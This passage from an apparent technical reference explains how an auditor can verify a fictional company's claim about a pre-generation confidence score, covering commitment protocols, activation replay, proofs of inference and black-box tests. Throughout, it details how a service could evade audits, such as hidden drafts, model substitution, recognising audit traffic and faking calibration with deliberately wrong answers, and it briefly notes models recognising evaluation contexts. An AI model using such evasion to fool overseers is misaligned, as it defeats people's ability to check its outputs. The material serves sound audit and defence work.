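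To test Norvale's probe in this way, an auditor would add the probe's direction to the activations and count how often the model declines to answer. A change in the displayed score would prove nothing, because adding the direction raises that score by arithmetic. The auditor should also repeat the test with random directions of the same size, since any large disturbance can change a model's behavior.

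### What an auditor may conclude

| Result | Justified conclusion | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation: the score tends to be higher when the model is right | Customers in this domain can use it to decide which answers to check | Whether the score needs the model's activations |
| Prediction: on new questions, the score beats the agreed question-only predictor by the promised margin | The activations add useful information beyond what that predictor found in the text | Whether this information concerns truth or only consistency |
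| Intervention: the probe's direction changes how often the model abstains, and random directions don't | The model's behaviour depends on that direction | Whether the score is accurate |

Norvale promises a better prediction and doesn't say that its model uses the score, so the auditor can pass or fail the claim without an intervention. If steering had no effect, that would not refute the claim, because a probe can read useful information that the model never uses. The auditor would need an intervention if a developer also claimed that the model declines to answer because its internal confidence is low.

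## Checking that the score came first and from the deployed model

Even if a score beats every question-only predictor, two doubts remain about the invented Norvale claim. The service may draft a hidden answer, score it, and display the score as though it had come before the answer. Or Norvale may show the auditor one model and serve customers another. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli et al., 2026) describes a form of this substitution called fairwashing, in which a provider uses a biased model for its users and swaps in an unbiased one during an audit.

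Recomputing every displayed score from extracted activations removes much of the first doubt. Auditors who can't extract activations need other methods, as does anyone checking the live service after the extraction session ends.

### Fixing the score before the answer exists

At a temperature above zero, the random numbers that decide each token come from a seed, a starting number that determines all the others. An auditor can use the seed to force an order:

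1. The auditor sends a question, and the service processes the prompt to the end of prefill.
2. The service computes the score and sends a commitment to it, which is a hash of the score, the question, the release number and a long random string.
3. The auditor records the commitment and only then sends a random seed.
4. The service generates the answer from that seed and sends it with the score and the random string.
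5. The auditor recomputes the hash. A trusted party with a copy of the model generates the answer again from the same seed and compares the two.

Norvale can't change the score after step 2, and it can't know which answer the seed will produce until step 3. *VeriLLM* (2025) uses the same order to choose which parts of a computation to check, and takes its seed from a hash of all the participants' commitments. That would be unsafe with a single developer, because Norvale could keep trying random strings until the seed produced an answer that suited the score. The auditor should therefore supply the seed.

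Norvale could instead send the score openly in step 2, which would prevent later changes just as well. But a commitment hides the score from the people who grade the answers. It also lets Norvale lock in the scores for all 2,000 questions with one hash before it receives any seed.

The protocol fails without the comparison in step 5. Norvale could draft an answer, commit to a score for it, ignore the seed and display the draft. Sending the same seed again wouldn't expose this, because the service could store the draft and return it a second time.

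Even the full protocol can't rule out every draft. Norvale could draft five answers with its own seeds, commit to the share that agree as its score, and discard the drafts. That score wouldn't depend on the displayed answer, but the service would have generated tokens before computing it, which the claim excludes. At temperature zero the protocol proves nothing, because the seed has no effect and a draft would normally be identical to the final answer.

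### A test that needs only repeated questions

If Norvale won't accept seeds, an auditor with an ordinary account that displays the score can ask the same question many times. This test comes from this reference's own reasoning, not from a published method.

Write S for the displayed score, Y for the mark (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one) and Q for the question. The covariance of score and mark, which measures how far they rise and fall together, has two parts:

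> Cov(S, Y) = Cov(E[S | Q], E[Y | Q]) + E[Cov(S, Y | Q)]

The first part compares different questions, and is positive if questions with higher average scores also have higher success rates. The second compares repeated answers to the same question. A pre-generation score is the same for every answer to a question, so the second part is zero. A score computed from the answer can separate good answers from bad ones, and the second part is positive when it does.

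Suppose the model answers a question correctly 60% of the time. A good pre-generation score is 0.60 on every attempt. A score read from the finished answer might be 0.90 for right answers and 0.15 for wrong ones. Its average would also be 0.60 (0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.15), so the auditor can tell the two scores apart only by comparing individual attempts.

The auditor first uses a trial run to find questions that the model gets right between about 30% and 70% of the time, since questions it always gets right or always gets wrong contribute nothing. The auditor then asks each chosen question ten times, in separate conversations and in random order, and calculates AUROC over the ten answers to each question. The average of these values is the within-question AUROC, which should be 0.5 for a pre-generation score.

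If a question has five right and five wrong answers and no ties, chance alone gives its result a standard deviation of √(11/300), or about 0.19. The average over 200 such questions has a standard deviation of about 0.014, so it would fall between 0.473 and 0.527 for 95% of honest services. A score that uses the answer can average far outside that range, as the late probe in the looped-model study did on logic puzzles.

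The auditor should also check whether the score for one prompt varies between runs. Small numerical differences may change the last decimal, but a score that jumps between 0.15 and 0.90 can't come from the prompt alone.

| How the service produces the score | Scores for the same prompt | Within-question AUROC | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe at the end of prefill | Constant, apart from numerical noise | 0.5 | Passes, correctly |
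| Probe on all or part of the displayed answer | Vary | Above 0.5 | Caught |
| New random draft each time, then discarded | Vary | 0.5 | AUROC misses it, but the variation reveals it |
| Stored score from earlier drafts | Constant | 0.5 | Missed |
| Probe on the displayed answer, at temperature zero | Almost constant | Usually undefined | Missed |
| Probe at the end of prefill, with some requests sent to a weaker model | Vary | Above 0.5 | Looks like a late score, but the fault is in identity |

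AUROC doesn't detect the discarded draft because the displayed answer uses new random numbers. Even when the draft is right and gets a score of 0.90, the displayed answer is right only 60% of the time, so right and wrong displayed answers have the same average score, 0.60.

If some requests go to a weaker model, both the score and the accuracy are lower on those requests, even though each model computes its score before answering. A high within-question AUROC therefore refutes the claim but doesn't show which part is false. A result near 0.5 is only weak support, because a developer can also pass by storing scores and reusing them.

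### Response times

Seeing the score before the first word of the answer doesn't prove that the score was computed first, because the service decides when to send each piece and can hold back a finished answer until it has displayed the score. A short factual answer may be only ten tokens long. At 100 tokens per second, drafting it takes a tenth of a second, which an outsider can't reliably distinguish from network delay or time spent in a queue, so a slow response doesn't prove that the service drafted an answer first.

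Timing is more informative for models that reason at length. If the score for a newly written question arrives after half a second, and the model then reasons for 40 seconds, the service almost certainly didn't finish the same reasoning before returning the score. It could still have computed the score using a smaller model or a draft written without reasoning.

If the auditor has already reproduced the displayed scores from activations, timing affects only whether the live service has the scores early enough to pass a hard question to a stronger model, not whether they are genuine.

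### Replaying the prompt

The second doubt is whether the score came from the deployed model. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways a provider could save money without users noticing: using a smaller model at busy times, compressing weights, skipping layers, shortening the reasoning budget, or returning a stored answer to a similar question. Differences can also arise by accident. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) mentions a bug in Anthropic's service that degraded the model's output for weeks without being detected.

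The most direct check is replay. A trusted party runs the same prompt through the agreed release and compares the activations with those the live service recorded. The two sets won't match exactly, because computers round numbers, so the result depends on the order of the additions, which changes with the hardware and the other requests in progress. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature zero produced 80 different outputs. The comparison therefore needs a tolerance for numerical error.

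*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) presents such a comparison. For every 32 new tokens, the service packs the positions and values of the 128 largest activations in the model's last layer into a 258-byte code. It makes another code for the prompt. A verifier later feeds the whole text through the model in a single pass, which is much faster than generating it, and compares the values.

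Large activations are useful here because rounding disturbs them less. A computer stores each number as an exponent, which gives its rough size, and a mantissa, which gives its digits. Ong and colleagues compared the exponents at the 2,048th generated token for 2,000 requests to Llama 3.1 8B. Among the 128 largest activations, 99.5% of exponents matched, compared with 91.5% among all 4,096. At the most common number precision, their check rejects a code if more than 38 exponents differ or if the differences between mantissas are too large.

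The TOPLOC paper reports that, in tests on three models, its method detected every change of model, prompt or number precision and raised no false alarms. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) used the method to check work from untrusted computers and reports that a check can be up to 100 times faster than generating the text. Karvonen and colleagues found that TOPLOC's single fixed threshold misses smaller changes, such as compression of the weights. When they fitted a classifier to its measurements for each model, it detected four-bit compression well. An auditor should therefore set the tolerance from repeated, unaltered runs of the model under test.

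*DiFR* introduces two methods, one of which, Activation-DiFR, uses a shared random matrix to reduce the activations at each token to a few numbers, then measures how far apart the provider's and the verifier's numbers are. It distinguished a model compressed to four bits from the original with an AUROC above 0.999 after only two output tokens. Detecting a subtler change, to the precision of the model's stored attention values, took up to 20 tokens on the noisiest model.

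A match under TOPLOC or Activation-DiFR shows that the text and activations are consistent with the model, but not how the provider chose the text. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a dishonest provider could write anything, run it through the right model afterwards, and submit activations that match perfectly.

This gap matters less for a pre-generation score. The auditor wrote the question, and the model samples no tokens before the end of prefill. If the activations at the end of prefill match, and the agreed probe produces the displayed score from them, that score is the one Norvale promised, however the service produced the answer. The service should record activations from the layer that the probe reads. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) reports that checks of the last layer can miss changes made earlier in the model.

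The same gap exists when the auditor compares scores with answers. Norvale could run the full model through prefill to get the score and then let a cheaper model write the answer. Token-DiFR, the other method in *DiFR*, can detect this if the verifier knows the seed. For each token, the software adds noise derived from the seed to the model's raw score for every candidate token and picks the highest total. The verifier repeats the calculation and measures how much higher the total is for its own choice than for the provider's. More than 98% of tokens matched exactly between honest runs. The method detected four-bit compression within 300 tokens but needed 1,000 to 5,000 to detect subtler changes. It is also suitable for comparing the answers in step 5 of the commitment protocol.

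To replay a request, the verifier needs the weights and the complete prompt, including any hidden instructions. For a closed model like Norvale-2, the replay therefore has to take place under the developer's control or with someone the developer trusts. The service must also be unable to recognise test requests. Karvonen and colleagues warn that a provider could behave well only at temperature zero, where outsiders can check it most easily. The auditor should therefore use ordinary accounts and settings, and name the requests to replay only after the service has recorded their activations.

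### Comparing outputs

If the live service doesn't record activations, the auditor can send the same questions to it and to the copy in the extraction session, then compare the results. It is best to start with the scores, which should agree on every prompt apart from numerical noise, so even a few clear mismatches need an explanation. But matching scores don't show that the same model wrote the answers.

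Comparing accuracy is a weak test of whether the score came from the deployed model. Suppose the service sends one request in ten to a weaker model that is right 60% of the time instead of 75%. Overall accuracy falls by only 1.5 percentage points. If each side of the comparison uses its own 2,000 questions, the margin of error for the difference is about 2.7 points, so the auditor would probably miss the drop.

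Tests that use the whole text can do better. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) take one answer per prompt from the public service and rank it among answers from a trusted copy of the model. If the service runs the same model as the copy, the ranks across prompts spread evenly from lowest to highest. According to Karvonen and colleagues, the test typically uses 100 reference answers per prompt and doesn't reliably detect eight-bit compression.

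Honest services also use different settings. *API-TAIL* (2026) notes that temperature, penalties for repetition and default instructions all change how likely a model's answers look, and it designs its test to allow for them. One audit of 200 requests cost less than $0.16 in fees. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) also warns that changed instructions can cause false alarms, and it estimates what share of requests went to a substitute. This is less of a problem in a confidence audit, because the developer and the auditor have already agreed on the settings and can use them for both copies. If the product uses tools, the auditor can also check which tools it chooses. *AgentProv* (2026) compares these choices, and its test rejected all 630 pairs of models in the evaluation.

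A determined provider can still evade tests of this kind. Karvonen and colleagues adjusted the temperature of a compressed model until its answers looked as likely, on average, as the original's. A detector based on that average then did little better than guessing, while Token-DiFR still worked.

### Secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area and sign a statement that identifies the code they loaded. If Norvale ran its service this way, the auditor could inspect the code once, confirm that it computes the score before the first token, and then check the signature on each response. This could show that the score came first and from the deployed model, without revealing the weights to customers.

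The result is only as reliable as the hardware. Song objects that the method shifts trust to the chip maker's keys, its firmware and its protection against leaks, and that it doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. The signature identifies the code but doesn't show whether the code does what the developer claims, so someone has to read the code. The signature must also cover the weights and the probe, or Norvale could load a different model into approved code.

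A receipt signed by Norvale itself is much weaker because, as Song notes, it comes from the party whose cheating the check is supposed to detect. But it leaves a record that Norvale can't easily disown if a later replay contradicts it.

### Proofs of inference

A cryptographic proof can replace trust in hardware. The developer publishes a commitment to the weights and attaches to each result a proof that the committed model produced it. If the proof is zero-knowledge, the verifier learns nothing else about the weights.

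Such proofs used to take too long for large models. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proved a 32-billion-weight model's computation over a complete 4,096-token sequence in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, for 6.4 cents. The proof covers every step, including random choices made from a seed that the client helps to determine. But it applies to a version of the model that computes with whole numbers, and that version's most likely next token matches the original's at only 86.3% of positions. Norvale would have to serve that version to customers and test its score again. The proof also isn't zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 such proofs would reveal a closed model's weights.

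Solberg also describes FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that hides the weights and works on a model with 400 billion parameters. It handles 1,024 tokens at a time and doesn't check sampling. Neither limit matters much for a score that depends only on a short question, so FlashProve may suit a pre-generation score better than *Sable* does. The developer would still have to add the probe to the computation FlashProve proves.

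Several proposals from 2026 check only a random sample of the computation. In the one by Anchuri and colleagues, the server commits to all its activations, and the client then picks a random output value. The client uses the true weights to check that this value follows from the values that feed into it, then picks one of those at random and repeats the check back to the input. To check a confidence score, the client could start at the displayed score. The method detects a substitute model that behaves very differently, but a lightly compressed copy might pass.

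Baser and colleagues also have the server commit to its numbers before the client reveals which parts it will check. On a model with 13 billion weights, their method added 0.97% to the server's time and detected 96% of the attacks they tried, compared with 83% for TOPLOC. They designed some of these attacks to defeat existing methods, so the comparison may favour their own. They caution that checking the commitment alone doesn't establish where the numbers came from.

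Song's system samples the computation that the service runs, so the developer doesn't need to switch to a whole-number version. But at its default settings, it accepts a response even if just under half of the computation or just under half of the tokens break the rules. Developers can choose stricter settings, but the proof then takes longer.

| System | What it checks | Model tested | Time to prove | Hides the weights from the verifier |
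|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solberg | Every step of a whole-number version | 32 billion weights | 92.5 seconds | No |
| Song | Random samples of the served computation | 0.6 billion weights | 450 seconds | Intended, but one part of the security proof is unfinished |
| Anchuri and colleagues | Random paths from output to input | 7 billion weights | Milliseconds | No |
| Baser and colleagues | Selected layers | 13 billion weights | 0.1 seconds | No |

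A proof doesn't record when the computation took place. Song says his proof shows that the provider holds a valid record of the computation, which the provider could have produced after the answer. This leaves open whether the score was computed before the answer, but if the score depends only on the prompt, the timing doesn't affect its value.

### Why correct inference is not enough

Even if Norvale proves that its committed model and probe produced every displayed score, the scores could still be misleading, because Norvale chose the model and the probe.

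*Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) proves that for any ordinary neural network and any chosen region of inputs, another network exists that gives identical outputs outside the region and shifted outputs inside it. The developer can therefore change the confidence on chosen inputs. A proof of correct inference accepts the altered network because that network did compute those numbers.

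Their example is a lender whose model declines to decide when its confidence is low. The lender wants to turn away a certain group without openly refusing its members, so it makes the model report low confidence for them. The model still predicts their outcomes correctly, so an accuracy audit finds nothing wrong. The applicants face extra reviews and demands, and some give up.

Rabanser and colleagues respond with a zero-knowledge proof of calibration, which works as follows:

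1. The developer commits to the model. The reference set, the number of score groups and the tolerance are public.
2. For every item in the set, the developer proves that the committed model produced the prediction and its confidence.
3. The proof sorts the items into groups by confidence and adds up confidence and correct predictions in each group, while keeping these totals hidden.
4. The developer proves whether the gap between confidence and accuracy is below the tolerance in every group. The auditor learns only whether the model passed.

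They tested the manipulation and the proof on five classifiers. In the table, CalE is the calibration error in the score group the manipulation targeted.

| Data | Items in the targeted region | Accuracy before and after | ECE before and after | CalE after | Proof time per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial points | 5.3% | 97.6%, 97.6% | 0.033, 0.091 | 0.372 | 0.033 seconds |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 1.0% | 84.0%, 83.9% | 0.066, 0.182 | 0.585 | Under 333 seconds |
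| UTKFace (ages from faces) | 22.9% | 56.9%, 57.0% | 0.067, 0.173 | 0.329 | About 333 seconds |
| Credit (loan repayment) | 2.2% | 91.7%, 91.8% | 0.009, 0.029 | 0.114 | 0.42 seconds |
| Adult (income) | 8.4% | 85.0%, 84.9% | 0.011, 0.023 | 0.092 | 0.73 seconds |

Accuracy barely moved, while calibration got worse in all five cases. But on the credit and income data, the manipulated models would still meet Norvale's tolerance of 0.05 for average error, and they fail only because the proof checks each group separately.

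The result for photographs may overstate how easy detection is. Only 1% of the images belonged to the targeted region, and changing the confidence of 1% of items can raise ECE by at most 0.02. The reported increase was 0.116, so confidence probably changed on other images too, and a more precise manipulation would be harder to detect.

Detection also depends on what the reference set contains. As Rabanser and colleagues removed more of the targeted items from the set, the manipulation became much harder to detect. When they had removed all of them, only slight underconfidence remained, probably because the manipulation had also affected similar items nearby. If Norvale distorted its scores on questions about one country, a test set without such questions would probably miss it, however strong the cryptography. This is another reason for the auditor rather than the developer to choose the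 set.

The public tolerance also has to be chosen carefully. Rabanser and colleagues suggest 0.01 to 0.03 as a realistic margin for expected calibration error (ECE), and advise auditors to consider the domain, the consequences of errors and the statistical uncertainty. The proof compares the observed gaps with the tolerance without correcting for chance, so with small groups and a strict tolerance it would usually reject even a perfectly calibrated score. A failure doesn't prove bad intent, since an honest developer's model can also be poorly calibrated.

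Time and data transfer are the main obstacles for larger models. A set of 2,000 items takes about a minute at 0.033 seconds per item, but almost eight days at 333 seconds, with about 2.5 terabytes of data exchanged between the two sides. The figures for images are partly estimates, and the image classifiers are far smaller than a commercial language model.

Rabanser and colleagues tested only classifiers, not language models' pre-generation scores. A classifier produces its prediction and confidence together, and the proof can compare the prediction with a known label. A language model writes free text that has to be graded, so the auditor would have to supply the grades after the model had answered.

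For Norvale, the auditor sees the scores and the marks and can calculate the calibration error without a proof. But the auditor can't see whether the scores came from the committed model and probe, so a proof would be useful mainly for showing that they did.

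## What an audit through the public interface cannot settle

Without recorded activations, secure hardware or cryptographic proofs, an auditor has only an ordinary user account. How much the auditor can settle with it depends on whether it displays the confidence score.

If the public interface returns the confidence score, the auditor can test discrimination, calibration and scope, and may find evidence that refutes the rest of the claim. If the interface returns only answers, the auditor cannot test the score itself, and asking the model how confident it is would not test it either. The auditor can still refute the invented Norvale claim if the ceiling on AUROC is below 0.80, but a higher ceiling would leave the claim unsettled.

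Some products hide the confidence score but use it, for example to attach a warning to doubtful answers. The auditor can then check whether answers with a warning are wrong more often than answers without one. This tests the score at only one cut-off and does not settle whether it is calibrated.

Developers can also change what an interface returns. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lists eleven providers of language models, four of which returned no token probabilities in March 2025. Several large providers had removed or restricted one setting after researchers used it to reconstruct a model's full probabilities. An audit contract should therefore require the developer to keep the score visible until testing ends.

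### Four systems that can show the same number

A pre-generation score depends only on the prompt, so any program that assigns the same numbers to the same prompts looks the same from outside. Norvale's displayed score could come from at least four systems:

- An internal reading. A probe computes the score from Norvale-2's activations at the end of prefill, as the claim says.
- A separate classifier. Norvale runs its own question-only predictor and displays the result.
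- A hidden draft. Norvale-2 writes one or more answers, another program grades them, and the service displays the grade before it displays an answer.
- A prepared table. The service recognises known test questions and looks up a score that someone worked out in advance. For all other questions it uses a cheaper method.

| What the auditor does | Internal reading | Separate classifier | Hidden draft | Prepared table |
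|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks a newly written question | Works as before | Works as before on familiar topics | Works as before | Has no entry |
| Asks the same question again | Same score | Same score | New score, unless the service stored the first | Same score |
| Raises the temperature | Same score | Same score | Score usually changes, unless drafts use a fixed temperature | Same score |
| Compares scores before and after a new release | Scores change | Same scores until the developer retrains it | Scores change, unless the service stored them | Same scores until the developer updates it |

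Raising the temperature can't change the activations at the end of prefill, but it makes drafts less alike, which lowers a score based on how many drafts agree. An honest service might account for the temperature when it converts scores to probabilities, but that wouldn't change the order of the scores.

A new release is a good time to test where the scores come from. If many of Norvale's answers change but every score stays the same to the last digit, the scores don't come from the new model.

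These observations cannot distinguish an internal reading from a good enough classifier. Norvale could train a classifier to reproduce the probe's scores, and the more closely it matched them, the fewer questions would reveal the difference. The auditor's question-only predictor can expose a weak classifier but not a strong one. Norvale is also better placed to build a strong one, because it can train on far more of its model's answers than an auditor can collect.

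A stored draft is just as hard to distinguish from an internal reading or a classifier. The prepared table is the easiest to detect because it has no entry for a question the auditor has just written. A service that combines a table with a probe will rank published questions better than new ones.

In the manipulation experiment by Goyal and colleagues, too, a network given only predictions did no better than chance. Access to activations would let an auditor tell most of these systems apart, though not with certainty, because developers can train a model so that a reading of its internals no longer measures what it once did.

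### The blind spot of a single interface

Researchers have worked out how much a fairness auditor can miss when limited to a single interface. They usually consider a platform whose model accepts or rejects people, such as job applicants, and an auditor who compares the acceptance rates of two groups.

Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, assume that the platform knows the auditor's questions and the fairness measure, and that it controls the only interface the auditor can use. If the platform's real model would fail, the platform looks for a set of answers that passes and returns those instead. It will find one unless every possible set of answers fails. The auditor then reaches a correct verdict about the interface and a wrong one about the service that customers use. More questions don't help, because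 the platform can make the additional answers fit too. (The paper also has a formula for how much manipulation stays hidden, but at the paper's own 80% threshold it gives a negative share, so only the general argument is safe to use.)

This argument applies to some parts of the claim about confidence scores more than others. Two parts, that the score is computed before the answer and that it comes from inside the model, are about how the service produces the number. Very different computations can produce the same scores and answers, so an audit through the public interface is at least as limited in testing these two parts as it is in testing fairness.

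Discrimination and calibration are harder to fake than equal rates of yes decisions across two groups. A platform can equalise those rates without knowing which decisions are correct, but Norvale has to know which answers are likely to be wrong in order to score them lower than right ones. If the questions are new and private, that requires the ability Norvale claims to have.

Norvale could still cheat in two ways. It could do more work on the auditor's questions than on its customers', for example by checking each answer with a web search before scoring it. Or it could change the answers instead of the scores. Suppose Norvale-2 is right 70% of the time and its probe is worthless. For a random third of the questions, the audit interface gives a deliberately wrong answer and a score of 0. All other answers get a score of 0.70. These scores are perfectly calibrated, and their AUROC is 0.81.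 No question-only predictor can identify which third the service picked, so the score also beats any such predictor by a wide margin. The score therefore meets all three of Norvale's thresholds, even though it contains no information about the model's real mistakes.

Accuracy falls from 70% to 47%, but the developer's claim doesn't cover accuracy, so an auditor should always check whether customers get equally accurate answers.

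### Comparing the audit account with an ordinary one

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues recommend a second source that the platform doesn't manipulate, such as the interface that ordinary users see. The revised version of their paper notes that researchers found significant differences between TikTok's official data interface and its public one during the 2024 European Parliament elections. The two sources don't have to match perfectly, as long as the auditor knows how often they would disagree on an honest platform.

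Write q for that honest rate of disagreement, and γ (gamma) for the share of questions on which the platform treats the auditor differently. The expected share of disagreements is then:

> γ(1 − q) + (1 − γ)q

The first term counts manipulated answers, except where a chance difference cancels the manipulation. The second counts chance differences on the remaining questions.

Suppose the auditor sends Norvale 100 questions through both the audit account and an ordinary account, and counts two scores as disagreeing if they differ by more than 0.02. Without manipulation, 5% of the pairs disagree because updates reach some machines before others. The auditor would then expect five disagreements and see ten or more less than 3% of the time, so the auditor treats ten or more as the sign of manipulation.

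| Share of questions on which Norvale treats the auditor differently | Expected disagreement | Chance of detection with 100 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | Under 3% (a false alarm) |
| 5% | 9.5% | About 48% |
| 20% | 23% | Over 99.9% |

With 500 questions and a limit of 34 disagreements, the chance of detecting the 5% manipulation rises to about 99%. But an auditor who used only the audit account would detect neither manipulation, however many questions they sent.

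This method applies to confidence scores more easily than the argument about the blind spot does, because the auditor can send identical questions to both accounts. The formula is also slightly conservative here, because two changes to a score with many possible values rarely cancel out the way two changes to a yes-or-no answer do.

The auditor has to measure independently how often honest accounts disagree, for example by comparing two ordinary accounts. If Norvale claims that honest accounts disagree on 23% of questions and the auditor believes it, the 20% manipulation looks normal and goes undetected at least 95% of the time. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove this in general and compare it to the rule that financial auditors must be independent of their clients.

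They also simulated an audit with US income data and reported a detection rate of 70% with 127 comparisons. Their formula gives nearly 100% for the same inputs, so an auditor should plan for more comparisons than the formula indicates.

If the two accounts disagree too often, the service treats them differently, possibly because of a fault rather than deception. If they agree, the measured AUROC and calibration probably apply to customers too. But agreement doesn't show how the service computes the score, since both accounts could be displaying a grade from the same hidden draft.

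### Choosing questions more cleverly

Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) prove in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* that choosing each question based on earlier answers doesn't reduce the auditor's blind spot when the model is very flexible.

They allow the platform to change its model after the audit, on one condition. It must keep its answers to the audited questions, since the auditor could ask those again. If the platform's models can fit any pattern of answers, the gap between two groups' share of yes decisions can vary by as much as:

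> 2 − (share of group A audited + share of group B audited)

The gap always lies between −1 and 1, so a value of 2 means the audit has ruled out nothing. The formula depends only on the number of audited cases in each group, so choosing questions at random works as well as any other method.

The proof is about demographic groups, but Godinot and colleagues say it extends to groups defined by the correct answers. It can therefore cover a confidence score that is either high or low, if the groups are the questions Norvale-2 gets right and those it gets wrong. The gap is the share of high scores among right answers minus the share among wrong ones, and AUROC equals (1 + gap) / 2. If the auditor tests 2,000 of 100,000 possible questions, taking 2% of each group, the gap can still vary by 1.96 and AUROC by 0.98.

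This worst case assumes that Norvale keeps its answers, changes only the scores, and doesn't care whether the new scores are any good. But it shows that an audit's confidence intervals apply to untested questions only if the service treats those questions like the tested ones. Random sampling makes that assumption reasonable for a service that stays the same and doesn't recognise the auditor, but it gives no protection against later changes.

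Godinot and colleagues also analyse a model that, much like the prepared table, stores a fixed number of answers and returns a default for everything else. With 1,000 possible inputs and 500 stored answers, the gap could still vary by about 1 even with the best choice of 300 audit questions. In experiments with ordinary classifiers on three datasets, more flexible models left more room for manipulation. Large language models are far more flexible than any of these models.

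### Keeping the right answers private

Knowing what honest answers should look like helps an auditor only if the platform doesn't know it too. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) describe an auditor who has a set of models that an honest platform might plausibly use. They assume that at least one of these models is fair. A platform that knows the set can always imitate a fair model from it, and will then appear both fair and honest.

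The auditor should therefore use private knowledge, such as labelled examples collected independently of the platform. The auditor becomes suspicious if the platform's answers differ from the labels more often than a good model's would. In tests with US employment data and celebrity photographs, platforms could hide differences of 10 to 20 percentage points between two groups. With 5,000 examples, the amount a platform could hide fell to zero for only one of the four tasks shown, recognising whether a person is smiling. Good models make few mistakes on this task, so the auditor could set a strict limit on how often the answers may differ from the labels.

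A sealed test set gives a confidence auditor the same kind of private knowledge, and more protection. In these fairness audits, the labels only help to detect dishonesty, because the fairness measure doesn't use them. AUROC and calibration do use the right answers, so Norvale can't choose scores that will pass without knowing something about those answers. But Norvale can learn from published studies that an AUROC slightly above 0.80 is plausible for trivia, so a plausible AUROC is no evidence of honesty.

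### When the service recognises an audit

A provider can treat an auditor differently only if it recognises the audit. It can do so from the account name, the payment details or a sudden burst of 2,000 questions. According to Cai and colleagues, a provider could also compare prompts with known benchmarks, by exact wording or by meaning, and use the advertised model only for those that match. It could also stop substituting a cheaper model when it sees repeated prompts. The repeated-question test for earliness could therefore expose the auditor, who should spread the repeats over several accounts and days.

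The model may also recognise that it is being tested. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) examines how well open models distinguish 200 evaluation contexts from 200 deployment contexts, by asking them and by reading their activations. Such recognition is a smaller risk for Norvale's claim, because a short factual question looks the same whoever sends it.

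Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates how easily a test can miss behaviour that depends on a feature of the input. If a share ε (epsilon) of the test questions has the feature, the number needed to include at least one such question with probability 1 − η (eta) is about:

> ln(1/η) / ε

If a feature occurs in one test question in a thousand, an auditor needs about 3,000 questions for a 95% chance of seeing it even once, and one case is far too few to measure calibration. The feature can be innocent, as in one of Srivastava's examples, where someone in a snowy region buys a self-driving car that was tested in hardly any snow. But if the model's behavior depends on whether a question comes from the auditor's account, the test never shows how the model treats ordinary customers, and asking more questions doesn't help.

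Auditors can mix their questions into ordinary traffic to make the test harder to recognise. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* uses single natural queries, which are also hard to recognise as a test, but they can't show how a score varies when a question is repeated.

The auditor can also use accounts that other people open and pay for, with no visible link to the audit. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues suggest varying network addresses and imitating ordinary users' behaviour. They note in their 2025 paper that regulators' auditors currently have to notify platforms in advance. A private contract can avoid advance notice by permitting unannounced accounts without naming them.

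Customers' logs are harder to manipulate, because the service produced those answers and scores before anyone selected them for an audit. The auditor would ask several customers for a random sample of their stored questions, answers and scores, have people grade the answers, and compare the AUROC and calibration with the audit's figures. The auditor could also send the same questions through the audit account and compare the scores one by one. This works only if the customers kept the scores and full prompts, the release hasn't changed, and the questions aren't too private to share. The auditor should choose the customers, since Norvale could pick those for whom the score works best.

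Comparisons based only on answers are less sensitive. The test in *API-TAIL* raised false alarms in at most 6.9% of audits of each of 26 honest services. When a provider secretly sent 10% of requests to another model, the test detected this at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 cases.

### The case for testing only what customers see

A buyer could reasonably object that the origin of the score doesn't matter. A score from a separate classifier is as useful as one from a probe if it ranks answers well and its probabilities are accurate on the buyer's own questions. Even a score that relies on a hidden draft of the answer is acceptable if the price and delay are acceptable. The buyer can test the score on real traffic, so the service has no way to detect an audit.

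Black-box methods can also predict errors well, so a buyer may not need to read a model's internals. In *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries*, Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025) had a model answer a question, then asked it roughly 50 yes-or-no questions, such as "Do you think your answer is correct?" They trained a linear predictor on the probability of "yes" for each question, along with other confidence measures taken from the model's outputs. The table compares the predictor's AUROC for Llama 3 70B with that of a probe on the model's activations. The last column gives the predictor's result for GPT-4o mini, a closed model.

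| Questions | Follow-up questions | Probe on activations | Asking for confidence before the answer | Follow-up questions, GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (facts) | 0.953 | 0.712 | 0.556 | 0.678 |
| SQuAD (reading) | 0.894 | 0.707 | 0.510 | 0.711 |
| BoolQ (yes or no) | 0.901 | 0.865 | 0.770 | 0.778 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.964 | 0.948 | 0.583 | 0.700 |
| HaluEval (spotting hallucinations) | 0.600 | 0.597 | 0.492 | 0.653 |
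| WinoGrande (common-sense puzzles) | 0.545 | 0.551 | 0.480 | 0.617 |
| DHate (spotting hate speech) | 0.790 | 1.000 | 0.580 | 0.748 |

The follow-up method also carried over better to new questions. When Sam and colleagues trained both predictors on SQuAD and tested them on Natural Questions, the follow-up method scored 0.896 and the probe scored 0.490, slightly worse than guessing.

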